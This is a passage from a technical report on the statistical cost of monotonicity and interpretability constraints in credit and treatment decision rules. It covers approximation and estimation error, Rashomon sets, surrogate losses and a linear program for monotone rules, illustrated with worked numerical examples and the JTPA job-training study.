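Kitagawa and colleagues use an example in which one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and a higher value must never lead to a worse decision. Suppose these values occur with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the chances of a good outcome are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. The first-best rule accepts people with the values 0 and 2 but rejects those with the value 1, which the requirement forbids.

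| Values accepted | Permitted? | Values where the decision differs from first-best | Classification risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | No | None | 22% |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 40% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 | 42% |
| None | Yes | 0 and 2 | 58% |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 0 and 1 | 60% |

Changing the decision at the value 0 lowers accuracy by 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percentage points. Changing it at the value 1 lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points, and changing it at the value 2 lowers accuracy by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points. Refusing everyone with the value 0 satisfies the requirement with the smallest loss, so monotonicity lowers the best achievable accuracy by 18 points. The loss is large because the restriction forbids the right decision for a fifth of the population, whose outcomes are almost certain.

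The second-best rule can also be sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the chance of a good outcome at the value 1 were 0.33 instead of 0.30, accepting those people would reduce accuracy by only 17 points, and the second-best rule would accept everyone. The risk would barely change, but the acceptance rate would jump from 30 to 100 per cent. Training with some common losses leads to the worse of these two rules even when the better one is clearly more accurate on the data.

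The loss also depends on how the lender weighs its mistakes. If a default costs five times as much as a lost good customer, the cut-off is 5/6, and the best unrestricted rule accepts only people with the value 0. Any monotone rule that accepts them must also accept everyone else, including the half of the population with a 70 per cent chance of a bad outcome, so the best permitted rule is to refuse everybody.

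### A ceiling on the cost of monotonicity

A rule that ignores an input is always monotone in that input. The second-best rule is therefore at least as accurate as the best rule that leaves out the restricted inputs, and the approximation error is at most the accuracy those inputs add. In the example above, a lender who ignored the feature would do best to accept everyone, with a risk of 42 per cent. Using the feature without the restriction lowers that risk by 20 percentage points, and the restriction removes 18 points of that gain.

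*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) develops this idea for shape constraints in general. The ablation gap is the accuracy lost by removing the constrained inputs. According to the paper, researchers have reported the accuracy lost by requiring monotonicity on many data sets, but never the ablation gap alongside it. Without the gap, a small loss from the constraint is hard to interpret. The data may agree with the constraint, or the other inputs may simply predict the outcome well enough on their own.

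### Estimation error and the size of the class

The simplest way to learn a restricted rule is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the permitted rule with the fewest mistakes in the sample. It can choose a mediocre rule that happens to do well in the sample. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the standard bound, which is that the estimation error is at most 2e if every rule's error rate in the sample is within e of its true risk. If e is two percentage points, a rule with a true risk of 24 per cent and one with a true risk of 20 per cent may both have an error rate of 22 per cent in the sample, so the method may choose the worse rule.

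The more varied the rules in the class, the more likely one of them is to look much better than it is. Kitagawa and colleagues measure this variety by bracketing entropy. A bracket is a pair of prediction sets, one inside the other, and it covers every rule whose prediction set lies between them. Its width is the share of the population that is in the outer set but not the inner one. The bracketing entropy at width ε is the logarithm of the smallest number of brackets of that width that can cover the whole class. This is roughly the amount of information needed to identify a rule up to disagreements about a share ε of the population.

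With one input, a monotone rule is a threshold, and locating it to within a tenth of the population means choosing among about ten slices of the population. With two or more inputs, the boundary is a curve or surface that can bend in many places. For d inputs and a tolerance of ε, the entropy of the monotone sets is at most of order (1/ε)^(d−1). At ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this bound is a billion, ignoring constants.

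Kitagawa and colleagues use this to derive upper bounds on the average estimation error after n observations. The table gives the bounds' orders of magnitude without the unknown constants, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

| Inputs | Order of the bound | Value at n = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | 0.09 | About 5.6 times |
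| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.05 | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 0.40 | 1,024 times |

A bound of 0.4 on an error rate is nearly useless. To lower the bound to 0.1, a lender with ten inputs would need ten billion applicants, which is more than the world's population.

Suppose 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over ten inputs, each running from 0 to 1. If we divide this space into 10,000 equal cubic cells, each cell contains one applicant on average. Its sides have length 10,000^(−1/10), or about 0.4, so it spans about 40 per cent of the range of every input. We can learn very little from the data about where the boundary runs inside a cell.

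These bounds assume that the observations are independent draws from the population the rule will be used on, that the learner finds the permitted rule with the fewest mistakes, and that the requirement covers every input. They also assume continuous inputs with no extreme concentrations of people. Counts of late payments violate this last assumption, but this makes learning easier. Three counts with four possible values each allow only 64 different records, and a lender can learn about each one separately.

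*Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) shows that, for classes of this kind, minimising mistakes in the sample achieves the best possible worst-case rate, so a better proof would not remove the slow rates. In real populations, error may fall faster than in the worst case. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies the related problem of estimating a monotone score from n observations with d inputs. If the true score is constant on each of k boxes, as in a small decision tree, the paper's error bound for three or more inputs improves from order n^(−1/d) to (k/n)^(2/d), apart from logarithmic factors. With three inputs, ten boxes and 10,000 observations, these rates are about 0.05 and 0.01.

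### Why monotonicity leaves so much freedom

Monotonicity restricts a rule only through comparable pairs of applicants, meaning pairs in which one applicant is at least as good as the other on every input. If the d inputs are continuous and independent, a random pair is comparable with probability 2^(1−d). This probability is 1 with one input, 1/2 with two, and 1/512 with ten. With ten inputs, an applicant in a sample of 10,000 is therefore comparable with about 20 others on average. Inputs in real credit files tend to be correlated, which makes more pairs comparable, but the number still drops quickly as inputs are added.

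If every applicant in a group with a higher income than another also has more late payments, no two of them are comparable, so a monotone rule can accept any subset of the group and refuse the rest, however large the group is. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of people that the rules can divide in every possible way, and it is infinite for monotone rules with two or more continuous inputs.

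The guarantee is weaker if the requirement covers only some of the inputs, because the restriction then applies only to pairs of applicants who are identical on every other input. If one of those other inputs is continuous, hardly any two applicants match on it, and the restriction doesn't guarantee that the estimation error shrinks at all. The lender then needs another limit, such as a cap on the size of a decision tree.

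Linear rules are much less flexible. With ten inputs and a constant, they have 11 coefficients and a VC dimension of 11. Ignoring a term for the confidence level, the standard bound quoted by Dziugaite and colleagues is of order √(V/n) for a class of VC dimension V and n examples. At n = 10,000 this gives about 0.03, and quadrupling the data halves it regardless of the number of inputs.

An additive model with binned inputs falls in between. With ten inputs and 20 bins each, it has 191 free numbers, which gives a bound of about 0.14. A model with a separate cell for every combination of bins would have 20^10 cells, or about ten trillion. Without a cap on the number of bins, an additive score could also divide the applicants in the income example in any way.

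Linear rules may still be less accurate than monotone ones. Their approximation error may be much larger, since a straight boundary can miss patterns that a monotone boundary can follow. Practitioners often combine the restrictions, using an additive form to keep the estimation error down and requiring each curve to be monotone to rule out the reversals that an additive form alone would allow.

### When a restriction raises accuracy

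Dziugaite and colleagues use this trade-off to study interpretability without defining it. They assume only that someone can judge whether each classifier under consideration is interpretable, and they ask what happens when the learner must choose from the approved ones. The minimum risk in the approved class is always at least as high as in the full class. (They call this minimum risk the "approximation error", a term used here for the gap between the minimum risk and the risk of the first-best rule.) Requiring interpretability therefore lowers accuracy if the minimum risk rises by more than the estimation error falls, and raises accuracy if it rises by less. This explains why some researchers report a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability while others find none.

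If the sample is very large relative to the complexity of the full class, the unrestricted learner has almost no estimation error to reduce, so a restriction will either leave accuracy about the same or lower it. With less data, a restriction can improve accuracy. Suppose a lender has thousands of records of people two months behind on their bills, enough to know it should refuse them, but only 15 records of people five months behind. An unrestricted learner accepts the five-month group if most of the 15 happened to repay. A monotone learner always refuses them, since it would otherwise have to accept the two-month group too.

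If people five months behind really repay with probability 0.35, the unrestricted learner wrongly accepts them in about 11 per cent of samples. It therefore makes an average of 3.4 extra mistakes per 100 people in the group, while the monotone learner makes no extra mistakes. If they really repay with probability 0.55, the monotone learner makes 10 extra mistakes per 100. The unrestricted learner averages 3.5, because it wrongly refuses the group in 35 per cent of samples. A lender who considers only these two possibilities should expect the restriction to improve accuracy if it thinks the reversal (the 0.55 case) is less than about one-third likely.

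With 150 records, the restriction's advantage disappears. The unrestricted learner then almost never accepts a group that repays with probability 0.35, so the restriction prevents almost no mistakes. If the true probability is 0.55, the restriction still causes 10 extra mistakes per 100, compared with about one for the unrestricted learner. So a restriction is most likely to raise accuracy when records are few and the true relation probably has the required shape. As the sample grows, a norm that contradicts the data lowers accuracy more relative to the unrestricted learner.

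Dziugaite and colleagues add an exception to the idea that smaller classes are easier to learn. When the best rule in a class makes almost no mistakes, the error from a finite sample can shrink in proportion to C/n rather than the usual √(C/n), where C measures the complexity of the class and n is the sample size. Suppose the full class has C = 100 and contains a nearly perfect rule, while the restricted class has C = 25 but no such rule. At n = 10,000, this error is on the order of 0.01 for the full class and 0.05 for the restricted one. The exception matters little for credit decisions, where even the best rule makes many mistakes.

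A restriction can also make the best rule harder to compute. For example, a rule might accept anyone who matches at least one of three profiles, each a list of yes-or-no conditions. Many people would find such a rule easy to understand, but no algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule of this form in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The learner can avoid this difficulty because any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or this or this". If some three-profile rule fits the data perfectly, the learner can easily find a list that also fits. But with 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 possible conditions of this form, so the list may be unreadable, and the bound on the data needed to learn it is much higher.

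The analysis requires the approved class to be fixed before anyone looks at the training sample. If a developer trains a model, dislikes an odd curve and then bans such curves, the choice of class depends on the sample and the bounds no longer apply. Dziugaite and colleagues also treat interpretability as all or nothing and leave out disagreements about what is interpretable. Developers cannot choose the class in advance by theory alone, because, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, no purely theoretical analysis can determine the right balance before learning starts.

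### Many near-optimal models

Some researchers argue that requiring a model to be interpretable usually doesn't reduce accuracy on the kinds of data that lenders, courts and hospitals use. As *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts it, a trade-off arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. If many models are accurate, some of them are probably interpretable.

Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are about equally good. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. Semenova and colleagues suggest that a large Rashomon set may contain models that are sparse, fair or monotone.

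A simple calculation shows why a large Rashomon set might help. If one per cent of 100,000 models are near-optimal, a random selection of 526 models will include at least one of them with a probability above 99 per cent. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random, so they also prove a result that doesn't assume random selection. It requires that every near-optimal complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes in a model change the loss only slightly. Under these conditions, a Rashomon set large enough to contain many separate neighbourhoods of models contains many simple models.

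Both conditions can fail for the requirements in this report. A loss that counts mistakes violates the condition on the loss, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can reverse a decision. The closeness condition is plausible for simple forms, since a tree with enough branches can approximate almost any boundary, but much less plausible for a norm that forbids a particular pattern. If all the good models contain a strong reversal, no monotone model is close to any of them. In the three-value example, there are eight possible rules, and with a tolerance of ten percentage points the only near-optimal one is the first-best rule, which the norm forbids.

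### Noise in the outcomes

The next question is why so many data sets would have large Rashomon sets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to noise in the outcomes, such as the chance events that decide whether a borrower loses a job. They describe a sequence of steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model errs on 10 per cent of cases and noise then flips 20 per cent of outcomes at random, its error rate rises to 26 per cent and the variance of its mistakes from 0.09 to 0.19.
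2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is near-optimal, which makes it more likely that an even simpler class also contains a good one.

The researchers prove that uniform random flips increase the variance, and that the Rashomon ratio is higher for shallower trees under certain assumptions about the features and the leaves. In experiments on 19 data sets, the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs. When they added up to 25 per cent random label noise to 12 data sets, the number of near-optimal trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

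The evidence that simple models are accurate comes from step 3, where the analyst sees the simpler class do better on held-out data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) accordingly points out that the argument already leads to simpler models if it stops there. The higher ratio in step 4 does not itself show that simple models are accurate, because it compares each model with the best one in its own class, and all the models in a poor class could be equally bad.

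The formula for the approximation error shows more directly why restrictions reduce accuracy less when outcomes are noisier. If random noise flips each outcome with probability ρ < 1/2, then 1 − 2η is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ at every x. The first-best set and the ranking of all other sets stay the same, but every gap in risk is multiplied by that factor. With ρ = 0.2, the accuracy lost to monotonicity in the three-value example falls from 18 points to 10.8.

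But noise doesn't reduce the number of people affected. The monotone rule still refuses the fifth of the population that the first-best rule would accept. The source of the noise also matters. If the flips are clerical errors in the records, the lender measures a loss of 10.8 points, but the loss measured against what borrowers actually did is still 18 points. The real loss can therefore be large even when the loss measured in noisy data is small. Systematically biased records raise further problems.

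### How simple is simple enough

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems. In image recognition, the input determines the outcome, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Complex neural networks do far better than simple models there. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime is much less certain. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from extremely noisy maintenance records, and neither boosting nor support vector machines improved on logistic regression, a linear model.

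But Rudin regards linear models as too simple for most other problems. For example, the risk that a person will reoffend falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can represent that curve, whereas a linear model would fit a straight line. Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin attributes this belief partly to the simple models of the time, which were linear formulas and trees built by step-by-step heuristics. Modern algorithms can search for the best small tree directly. In Rudin's view, sparse additive models and optimised trees are accurate enough for most noisy problems with tabular data.

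The tree experiments by Semenova and colleagues suggest when simplicity starts to reduce accuracy. They trained models of increasing complexity on 52 public data sets. At first, the lowest training error fell as the model class grew, while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Beyond a certain point, the error levelled off and the ratio dropped because the additional models were mostly bad. A class at this turning point was often a good choice for predicting new data. A requirement that forces the analyst to use a simpler class will probably reduce accuracy.

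Analysts can seldom compute the Rashomon set itself, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easier test, which is to train several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The test is less informative about monotonicity, because several flexible algorithms may all perform well by learning the same reversal that a monotone model is forbidden to have. Their agreement then gives no reason to expect a monotone model to match them.

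## Why the training loss matters once rules are restricted

The bounds on estimation error assume that the learner finds the permitted rule with the fewest mistakes in the sample. Most training algorithms minimise a surrogate loss instead, which can lead to a different rule when the permitted rules are restricted.

A count of mistakes is hard to minimise because small changes to a rule usually leave the count unchanged. Suppose a lender deducts 5 points for every late payment and tries 5.01 instead. Usually no applicant crosses the threshold, so the algorithm gets no information about whether the change was in the right direction. If one applicant does cross, the count jumps. Kitagawa and colleagues consider exact minimisation often infeasible for problems of realistic size.

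A surrogate loss φ depends on the margin m = Y f(x), which is positive when the score and the outcome have the same sign. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). For a borrower who repaid, this loss is 0.5 if their score was 0.5 and 1.5 if it was −0.5. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, e^(−m), while logistic regression and many neural networks use the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)). All three losses are convex, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss reaches the global minimum, as long as the set of allowed scores is also convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed scores is allowed.

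### The classical guarantee

Zhang (2004) and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises mistakes. Take applicants who turn out well with probability η and give them all the score a. Their average penalty is

C(a, η) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a).

A loss is classification-calibrated if the score with the lowest average penalty is always positive when η is above one half and negative when η is below it. With exponential loss, for example, the best score is 0.69 for η = 0.8 and −0.42 for η = 0.3. All the common losses are calibrated. Minimising a calibrated loss therefore produces the first-best rule if the learner can choose the score freely at every x.

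A restriction takes away that freedom. For requirements that restrict only the prediction set, Kitagawa and colleagues prove that minimising a calibrated loss achieves the first-best risk if and only if the permitted class can achieve it. When a norm conflicts with the data, no permitted rule achieves that risk, so the lender can at best obtain the second-best rule.

Calibration doesn't guarantee even that, because it concerns only the sign of the best score. A restricted learner often has to make a mistake about one group to avoid a mistake about another. To choose well, it needs a loss that correctly measures how bad each mistake is.

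### Comparing the best yes with the best no

Kitagawa and colleagues take four steps to find the losses that do this. They limit scores to between −1 and 1, which doesn't exclude any prediction set.

1. At each η, find the lowest average penalty among scores that mean yes, C⁺(η), and among scores that mean no, C⁻(η). Call the difference ΔC(η) = C⁺(η) − C⁻(η).
2. For a given prediction set G, the best score uses the best yes inside G and the best no outside it. The surrogate risk of G is therefore a constant plus the integral of ΔC(η(x)) over G.
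3. The classification risk of G is also a constant plus an integral over G, but of 1 − 2η(x).
4. If ΔC(η) = c(1 − 2η) for some positive c, the two risks rank all prediction sets in the same order, whatever the population.

Hinge loss meets this condition. For a score a between −1 and 1, it equals 1 − m, so the average penalty is 1 + (1 − 2η)a. At η = 0.8, the best score for a yes is 1, with a penalty of 0.4, and the best score for a no is just below zero, with a penalty close to 1. The yes penalty minus the no penalty is −0.6, which equals 1 − 2η.

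The condition is also necessary. If a loss weights mistakes at two values of η incorrectly relative to each other, we can construct a population of two groups with those values, sized so that the loss ranks two prediction sets in the wrong order. Among the common losses, only hinge loss satisfies the condition, including when it is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) had already found that hinge loss has a similar special status in a different problem, where the learner must compress the data before classifying them.

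The three-value example shows how the other losses fail. The values 0, 1 and 2 have population shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and chances of a good outcome of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.8. The main choice is between accepting only people with the value 2, which has an error of 40 per cent, and accepting everyone, which has an error of 42 per cent. Accepting everyone corrects the decision at the value 0 but makes a mistake at the value 1, where there are 2.5 times as many people, so it is better only if a mistake at the value 0 is more than 2.5 times as bad per person.

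| Loss | Size of ΔC(η) | At η = 0.95 | At η = 0.3 | Ratio | Values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of mistakes | \|1 − 2η\| | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Hinge | \|1 − 2η\| | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Exponential | 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 6.8 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Logistic | ln 2 + η ln η + (1 − η) ln(1 − η) | 0.49 | 0.08 | 6.0 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Quadratic, (1 − m)² | (1 − 2η)² | 0.81 | 0.16 | 5.1 | 0, 1 and 2 |

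The exponential and logistic formulas assume that scores can be arbitrarily large. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 lowers the ratios to 6.2 and 4.0 but doesn't change the decisions.

The last three losses give too much weight to near-certain cases. Here this lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, but it can lower it by far more. If the chance of a good outcome at the value 1 were 0.20, the error rate would be 35 per cent if the lender accepted only applicants with the value 2, and 47 per cent if it accepted everyone. Minimising exponential loss would still lead the lender to accept everyone.

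The theorem is about what can happen in some population, so another loss may still lead to the second-best rule in a particular data set. For example, if the chance at the value 1 were 0.40, all the losses in the table would correctly lead the lender to accept everyone.

### Which sets of scores are safe

So far the requirement has restricted only the yes-or-no boundary. The scores that meet it don't form a convex set, so even a convex loss is hard to minimise over them. In the three-value example, the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) accept everyone and the scores (−0.1, −0.9, 0.1) accept only the value 2. Both meet the requirement, but their average, (0.4, −0.4, 0.1), doesn't, because it accepts the values 0 and 2 and refuses the value 1.

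A developer would therefore prefer to search a smaller, convex set of scores. Kitagawa and colleagues call a smaller set a classification-preserving reduction if minimising hinge loss over it still gives the second-best rule in every population where one exists. They prove that two conditions are sufficient:

- **A1:** Every score in the smaller set has a permitted prediction set at every threshold above −1 and up to 1.
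- **A2:** For every permitted prediction set, the smaller set contains the score that equals 1 inside it and −1 outside it.

The proof depends on a simple identity. For scores between −1 and 1, the hinge risk is

R_h(f) = ∫ from −1 to 1 of R({x : f(x) ≥ t}) dt,

which is twice the average classification risk over all thresholds t in that range. Take the scores (−0.5, −0.5, 1). At thresholds up to −0.5 they accept everyone, with a risk of 0.42, and at higher thresholds they accept only the value 2, with a risk of 0.40. The hinge risk is 0.5 × 0.42 + 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.81.

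Under A1, no threshold gives better decisions than the second-best ones, so the hinge risk is at least 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Under A2, the scores (−1, −1, 1) are available. They give the second-best decisions at every threshold, so their hinge risk is exactly 0.80.

The set of all monotone scores meets both conditions and is convex. Increasing linear scores between −1 and 1 meet A1 but not A2, since no straight line passes through −1, −1 and 1. In the example, the line with the lowest hinge risk is flat at 1, so it accepts everyone. Its hinge risk is 0.84, whereas any increasing line that accepts only the value 2 has a hinge risk above 1. So hinge loss also leads to the worse rule here, even though a linear score could represent the better one.

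Interpretability requirements often fix the form of the score in this way. Additive scores with several inputs also violate A2. For example, an additive score can accept everyone except people who have both a low income and late payments, but it can't equal 1 for everyone it accepts and −1 for everyone it refuses. A1 and A2 are sufficient but not necessary, so hinge loss may still work for such a model, though the developer has no guarantee that it will.

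### The linear program for monotone rules

For monotone rules, the hinge problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. With n applicants and a weight ωᵢ for each one, the learner chooses the scores f₁, …, fₙ to

maximise Σ ωᵢ Yᵢ fᵢ
subject to fᵢ ≥ fⱼ whenever Xᵢ ≥ Xⱼ, and −1 ≤ fᵢ ≤ 1.

Here Xᵢ ≥ Xⱼ means that applicant i is at least as good as applicant j on every input. If all mistakes are equally bad, every weight is 1.

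Suppose a sample of 100 people exactly matches the three-value population. At the value 0, 19 people turn out well and one doesn't, a surplus of 18. The surplus is −20 at 1 and 18 at 2. The program maximises 18f(0) − 20f(1) + 18f(2), with f(0) ≤ f(1) ≤ f(2). Raising f(0) above −1 requires raising f(1) at least as much, which lowers the total because 20 is greater than 18. The solution is therefore f(0) = f(1) = −1 and f(2) = 1, which makes 40 mistakes.

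The theorem holds for any population, so it also holds when the sample is treated as the population. The program therefore finds the monotone rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the sample, a task surrogate losses were meant to avoid. Earlier methods for finding such rules used mixed-integer programs, which require some variables to be whole numbers and can take far longer to solve.

The solution gives scores only for records in the sample. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest accepting a new applicant unless the rule refuses someone in the sample who is at least as good on every input. This keeps the rule monotone but is lenient towards applicants who are hard to compare with anyone. A cautious lender could use a stricter convention.

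### When an almost minimal loss is not enough

The guarantee for monotone scores requires the exact minimum. Kitagawa and colleagues show this with a feature that takes the values 1 and 2 equally often. Everyone with the value 1 turns out well and nobody with the value 2 does, but a permitted rule can never give the higher value a worse decision. The best permitted rules accept everyone or refuse everyone, and each is wrong half the time.

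The hinge risk of a monotone score is 1 + (f(2) − f(1))/2, so its minimum is 1, which any flat score achieves. If f(1) = −0.001 and f(2) = 0.001, the hinge risk is 1.001, almost the minimum, but the rule accepts exactly the people it should refuse, so every decision is wrong. An algorithm that stops slightly early could end up with such a rule.

This can happen only if the best permitted sets tie or nearly tie. Prediction sets shrink as the threshold rises, so if the set at threshold zero differs from the second-best set, the sets at all thresholds on at least one side of zero must differ from it too. If the second-best set is unique, the hinge risk of any score that makes different decisions therefore exceeds the minimum by at least the gap in classification risk between the second-best set and the next-best one. In the three-value example the gap is 0.02, so any monotone score with a hinge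 risk below 0.82 gives the second-best decisions.

The identity for hinge risk also suggests a remedy for near ties, which is to change the threshold. The hinge risk is twice the average classification risk over thresholds, so at least one threshold gives a classification risk no higher than half the hinge risk. In the two-value example, a threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone and lowers the error from 100 to 50 per cent. Once the scores are fixed, a developer can easily try several thresholds on held-out data and count the mistakes at each.

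### Logistic loss and flexible monotone models

Developers of credit models often use logistic loss because they want probabilities. The hinge theorem is a weaker objection to this than it seems, because the failure in the three-value example depends on restricting only the yes-or-no boundary. In that example, with scores limited to between −1 and 1, the exponential loss is lowest at 1, 0 and 0.69. These scores accept everyone at a threshold of zero, but they rank the value 0 above the value 2, which a monotone model cannot do.

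The choice of loss matters much less if the whole score must be monotone but can otherwise take any form. Isotonic regression fits the best such score to data. With one input, the standard algorithm starts from each group's average and merges neighbouring groups whose averages are in the wrong order. In the three-value example, it merges the values 0 and 1, whose average chance of a good outcome is (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.49. The fitted probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.80.

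*Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2019) shows that a single isotonic fit minimises every loss designed to estimate an average, including squared error. Statisticians had known this since the 1970s for a single ordering, and the paper gives explicit solutions for partial orders, which are needed with several inputs. The result also covers logistic and exponential loss once we convert the scores into probabilities.

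The same fit also gives the best permitted decisions at every threshold. With a cut-off of one half, the lender accepts only the value 2, which is the second-best rule. With the cut-off of 5/6 used when defaults are costly, it refuses everyone, which is again the best permitted rule. A lender that trains with hinge loss would have to reweight the data and retrain for each new cost ratio, because the scores of −1 and 1 don't show how close a decision was.

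However, a rule can make good decisions even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The fitted probability of 0.49 is far from the true chance at either value, 0.95 for one group and 0.30 for the other. A lender that used these fitted probabilities to set interest rates would overcharge the first group and undercharge the second. No other loss would fix this, because the restriction forbids ranking the two groups in the correct order.

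The result of Jordan and colleagues applies to requirements that specify only which records must score at least as high as which others, including the strong pairwise condition on mild and serious delinquencies. Under these requirements, the union and the intersection of two permitted prediction sets are also permitted. Statistical parity doesn't have this property. For example, two rules may each accept 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, while a rule that accepts anyone either one accepts takes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Families without the property, such as single-peaked curves, generally have no fit that is best for every loss.

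Boosted trees and neural networks with monotonicity restrictions fall in between. A large model may come close to the isotonic fit, and logistic loss is then a sensible choice. A small or heavily regularised model may not, and the choice of loss can then affect which applicants it accepts. In either case, counting mistakes on held-out data at several thresholds is a quick check.

### Linear scores and later theory

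With linear scores, minimizing logistic loss can miss the first-best rule even if the requirement permits it. Suppose three equally large groups have the values 0, 1 and 2 and repay with probabilities 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55. The first-best rule accepts the values 1 and 2, and a linear score can represent this rule. But logistic regression must fit an S-shaped curve to all three groups, and it gives the middle group a probability of about 0.36. The lender therefore refuses that group and loses 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. An isotonic fit would reproduce all three probabilities exactly.

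Medical researchers have the same problem with treatment rules, which they often restrict to linear policies because these are easy to interpret. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) studies rules that assign treatments over several stages. It warns that the policy that optimizes a surrogate loss within a restricted class generally has little connection with the unrestricted solution, and it looks for conditions under which the surrogate still works.

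Other recent work proves bounds that compare a rule with the best one in its own class. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) does this for many losses, with a correction called the minimizability gap. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses bounds of the same kind and defines this gap as the lowest expected loss in the class minus the expected loss if the learner could choose the best score separately at each point.

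These corrections can be large when a norm conflicts with the data. For monotone scores in the three-value example, the gap is 0.80 − 0.44 = 0.36 for hinge loss and 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18 for mistakes. A bound of this form adds the difference between the two gaps, so it allows the rule with the lowest hinge loss to be 18 percentage points worse than the second-best rule. The theorem on classification-preserving reductions shows that the rule is no worse. The newer bounds are more informative when the gaps are small, which is when the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly.

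### Choosing whom to treat

Weighted classification also works for deciding who should receive a public programme, even though each person's outcome is observed only with the programme or only without it. In a randomised experiment, each participant gets a label and a weight. If their outcome is positive, the label is the treatment they received, and the weight is the outcome divided by the probability of receiving that treatment.

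Suppose the experiment offers training to two thirds of applicants. Someone who received the offer and later earned $12,000 counts as a vote of $18,000 ($12,000 divided by 2/3) for offering training to people with the same record. Someone who earned the same without an offer counts as a vote of $36,000 against, because only a third of applicants received no offer. Kitagawa and colleagues show that their results on hinge loss also hold for these weighted votes, so the same linear program finds the best monotone treatment rule in the sample.

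Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan had already studied monotone treatment rules in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016, published in *Econometrica* in 2021). In one of their examples, a school awards scholarships based on grades and parental income, and its policy requires the grade cutoff to rise with income. They judge a rule by how far its average outcome falls short of the best permitted rule's, so any loss caused by the policy itself doesn't count against the rule.

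They approximate the boundary between treated and untreated students by a rising line made of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more straight segments. More segments can follow the best boundary more closely but also fit more noise. Their method estimates the average outcome for each number of segments, subtracts a penalty for overfitting and chooses the number with the highest result. The linear program of Kitagawa and colleagues searches all monotone rules directly, so the agency doesn't need to choose a number of segments. As the sample grows, its worst-case error shrinks at the same rate as that of the segment method.

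Both teams applied their methods to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment that offered job training and help with job searches for 18 months. Kitagawa and colleagues use the records of 9,223 applicants, two thirds of whom received the offer at random. The outcome is earnings over the next 30 months, minus an average cost of $774 for each person offered the programme. The rule may use only years of education and earnings in the previous year, and it must give priority to people with less education or lower earnings.

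They trained the rule on 6,917 people and evaluated it on the other 2,306.

| Rule | Share treated | Estimated gain per person over treating nobody | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone rule | 77.7% | $626 | −$618 to $1,869 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | $67 | −$1,425 to $1,559 |

The monotone rule's estimated benefit is $559 per person higher, but both intervals include zero and they overlap almost entirely. The whole difference comes from the 22.3 per cent whom the monotone rule leaves out. If the estimates are right, treating these people would make them about $2,500 worse off on average, and the programme's cost explains only $774 of that. An offer of training could reduce earnings for a while, for example by keeping people out of work, but a loss of this size may well be partly noise.

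The comparison also doesn't measure how much monotonicity reduces accuracy, because it includes no unrestricted rule that uses the same two inputs. Such a rule might do better by treating some people with more education ahead of some with less, or worse on new data by fitting noise.

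## How monotone models are built and checked

The linear program in the previous section finds the monotone rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the sample, but most lenders also want to know how likely each applicant is to default. They can estimate monotone probabilities with isotonic regression, boosted trees, additive models, lattices or neural networks. Some of these methods exclude certain monotone models, so they can lower accuracy more than the monotonicity requirement alone would.

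### Isotonic regression

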